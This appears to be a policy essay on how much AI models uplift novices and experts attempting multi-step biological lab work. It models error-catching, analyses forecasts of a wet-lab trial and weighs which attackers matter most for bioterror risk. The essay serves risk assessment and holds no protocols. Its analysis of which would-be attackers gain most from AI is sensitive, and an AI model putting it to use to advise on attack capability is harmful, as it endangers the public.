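| Change | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 48% |
| Model is right on 98% of steps in half of all projects and 82% in the rest | 38% | 56% |
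| Five independent attempts | 64% | 96% |
| Novice carries out 97% of steps correctly, expert 99% | 11% | 40% |
| Expert replaces 3% of right steps with wrong ones | 18% | 29% |

When errors cluster in some projects, others are nearly free of them, which raises the overall chance of success and helps novices most. Success also clusters by person, because some people are more able than others. Righetti gives an example from surgery, a 14-step procedure with a 3% error rate per step. Multiplying the steps together gives a 65% chance of success, but Righetti notes that this is too low, because a surgeon who has done ten operations well is probably better than average and so more likely to do the eleventh well. The Active Site results fit this, since more people finished all three tasks than you would expect from multiplying the separate success rates.

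Retries help a great deal if each attempt is a fresh chance, but much less if a person repeats the same mistake.

Imperfect execution lowers everyone's chances and prevents a better model from removing the expert's whole advantage. Even with a model that never made a mistake, the novice in the fourth row would succeed only 58% of the time, compared with 83% for the expert.

The last row may matter most for future models. With the 90% model, an expert who wrongly overrules 3% of correct steps still does better than the novice. With the 98% model, that expert succeeds only 50% of the time, compared with 72% for a novice who overrules no correct steps. This is a real possibility, given the earlier evidence that experts often reject correct advice. However, an expert who rejects a correct method may well replace it with another that works.

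The steps may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on 17 steps and 10% of the time on the last. Its average accuracy is 94%, but the novice succeeds only 16% of the time, compared with 60% for the expert. If a new version does as well on the hard step as on the others, the novice's chance of success rises to 85%, while the average benchmark score rises by only five points.

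### Can novices catch errors without expertise?

A novice might fix far more than 10% of a model's errors, because some ways of catching them require little knowledge of the subject. If feedback after every step let the novice fix half the errors, their chance of success with the 90% model would rise from 18% to 40%.

Failed experiments provide some feedback of this kind, which is probably the best objection to a large discount for overreliance. The objection is strongest when a failure shows its cause, as a program's error message often does. The sequencing results in the Active Site trial were less helpful because they showed participants that their DNA was wrong but not which choice to change.

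Comparing several models can also help, but only to the extent that the novice can tell which one is right when they disagree. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of steps and are never both wrong on the same step. A novice who notices every disagreement and always finds out which model is right would make no errors. A novice who picks one of the two answers at random would still be right on only 90% of steps, the same as with one model.

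Models also share errors, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. If half of each model's mistakes are shared, the novice sees two matching wrong answers on 5% of steps. Even if they resolved every disagreement correctly, they would have only a 40% chance of completing 18 steps. Agreement could also make the novice more confident in the wrong answer and less likely to look elsewhere.

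Models that check their own work raise p by removing errors before the user sees them. If a check removes half of a 90% model's errors, the novice's chance of success rises from 18% to 44%. However, the remaining errors are ones the model missed, and people may also find them harder to spot. If the novice then catches none of them and the expert catches only 30%, the novice's chance of success is 40% and the expert's is 53%. The novice still gains a lot, but the expert's advantage shrinks to 13 percentage points.

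AI agents can carry out many steps without asking the user to judge each one. SecureBio reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. An agent can test work like this on a computer, so its user has less to check. But the user may never see the steps that went wrong. In the data science experiment described earlier, most of the people who built a model with an agent missed the circular flaw in it, including most of the experts.

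Confident wrong output weakens all of these checks. A novice who doesn't doubt an answer won't compare models or ask for a second look, and may blame a failed experiment on their own clumsiness. Still, the objections are strong enough that an assessor shouldn't treat novices as unable to catch errors. The discount to estimated uplift should be largest for projects with slow, uninformative feedback, and small where software can test each step.

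### How much of the forecasters' mistake can reliance explain?

Forecasts of the Active Site trial provide a rare test of how well people estimate novice uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast what share of the trial's participants would complete all three core tasks.

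| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the LLM group was about 22 points too high. Reliance on AI can't explain all of this error, because the forecasters also expected nearly twice as many successes in the internet group as there were. The trial's planners overestimated that group too, assuming that 58.5% would succeed at assembling DNA when 18% did.

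The median forecasts imply that LLMs would multiply the completion rate by 2.25. Applied to the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, that multiplier gives about 15%. On this view, the forecasters' overestimate of what novices can do without AI accounts for 12 of the 22 points. The other 10 would cover reliance and every other reason LLMs helped less than expected, including chance. If the forecasters instead expected LLMs to add 15 points, the same overestimate accounts for only about 5 of the 22, which leaves 16 or 17.

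Errors that novices failed to catch could explain some of the remainder. By the earlier rough calculation, success at the DNA task might have doubled if every LLM user had started with a workable plan. If that had also doubled the number of people who finished all three tasks, the LLM group's completion rate would have been about 10%. That would remove 5 of the 22 points, or about a quarter of the miss. Overreliance may explain less than that, because some people may have chosen a bad plan without following a model's advice.

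Chance could explain much of the rest. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25, so they may have been right about the ratio. They overestimated how many more people would succeed with LLMs, since they expected a gain of 15 percentage points and the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

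The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, yet their medians imply that LLMs would make people 1.33 times as likely to succeed, close to the ratio of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core sequence by pooling data from all five tasks. With 17 virologists and such wide uncertainty, this may be a coincidence. But forecasters can misjudge how hard laboratory work is for beginners and still have a good idea of how much AI helps.

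After seeing the results, 65 of the respondents answered a second survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of an LLM group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The respondents may have overcorrected, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back at the DNA task, and fixing a bottleneck can quickly raise the success rate for the whole project.

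### Applying an old result to a new model

Even a good estimate of how much novices lose through reliance goes out of date. METR reports that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Developers may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial before each release. METR proposes larger trials about twice a year, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between.

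Assessors would then have to adjust the last trial's result for a newer model, and they can badly underestimate novice success if they assume the ratio of novice to expert success stays the same. In the 18-step example, an assessor who tested the 90% model would find that novices succeed 38% as often as experts. If experts with the next model succeed 87% of the time, applying the same ratio would predict a novice success rate of 33%, when the true rate is 72%.

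Assessors would do better to carry over the share of errors that novices catch and apply it to the new model's error rate. Researchers would have to measure that share first. The result would still be a guess, since the new model's errors may be harder to spot, but it would reflect that catching errors matters less when there are fewer of them.

METR warns that trials may underestimate or overestimate what people could do in practice. For example, a trial may underestimate it because other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. METR therefore advises policymakers not to rely on trials alone, and advises AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgent.

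The risk of waiting also depends on how a developer releases a model. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. When a model will be available to download, assessors should give little weight to mistakes that novices currently fail to catch, because later users may have better tools for catching them.

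Better evidence wouldn't be especially expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Finding people who can run trials is harder than funding them, since this one took a team of four more than a year. METR also wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert teams, though these teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

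### Does expert or novice uplift matter more?

The case for watching experts is that they need less help than novices and will be able to do dangerous things with AI sooner. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. On this view, an assessor who waits for a trial to show large novice uplift will notice the danger too late.

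One reason to watch novices is that they far outnumber experts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, a small rise in each novice's chance of causing a catastrophe could add more risk than a large rise in each expert's.

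*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how both views could be right. When an attack requires many difficult steps, the most likely attacker is highly capable, even though less capable people are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, less capable people can quickly become the more likely attackers. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on what people can do.

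Righetti's estimates show a similar switch. Righetti considers a future AI that raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could recreate a known virus from 1% to 11%, and the share of PhD laboratory biologists who could from 20% to 40%. By a rough calculation from Righetti's central figures, the biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk of an attack by a lone individual before this change and about a fifth after it. Graduates alone would account for more of the risk than the biologists once somewhere between 3% and 8% of graduates could recreate the virus.

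The Active Site trial is evidence that this switch hadn't happened for mid-2025 models. Its confidence interval excludes a 10-point gain, on tasks easier than the full procedure Righetti has in mind. But the trial didn't measure how much the same models would have helped experts in a laboratory, or how much newer models would help either group.

The switch also depends on how many people want to cause such harm, and the evidence on that is very poor. Righetti assumes that in any year a PhD biologist is ten times as likely to try as a science or engineering graduate. If biologists, graduates and the rest of the public were all equally likely to try, biologists would account for a fifth of the risk or less, even before any AI uplift. Much of the disagreement about whose uplift matters is therefore about intent, and better uplift trials can't resolve it.

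Groups are a danger as well as lone individuals. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who argue that the field neglects states and terrorist groups. A group can recruit someone to catch a model's errors, so an uplift estimate that was lowered because novices working alone miss those errors wouldn't apply to it.

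Experts' lower reliance on the model gives them a lead over novices, but it may be short. In the 18-step example, the novice leaves 90% of the model's errors uncorrected and the expert 40%, so the novice needs a model with an error rate 2.25 times lower to do equally well. The expert has an even chance of success when the model's error rate is about 9.4% per step, and the novice when it is 4.2%. If error rates halved every six months, the novice would match the expert's earlier result after about seven months. The delay would be longer given novices' poorer laboratory skills, and shorter if the expert caught fewer errors. Seven months would leave time for about one round of the twice-yearly trials that METR proposes.
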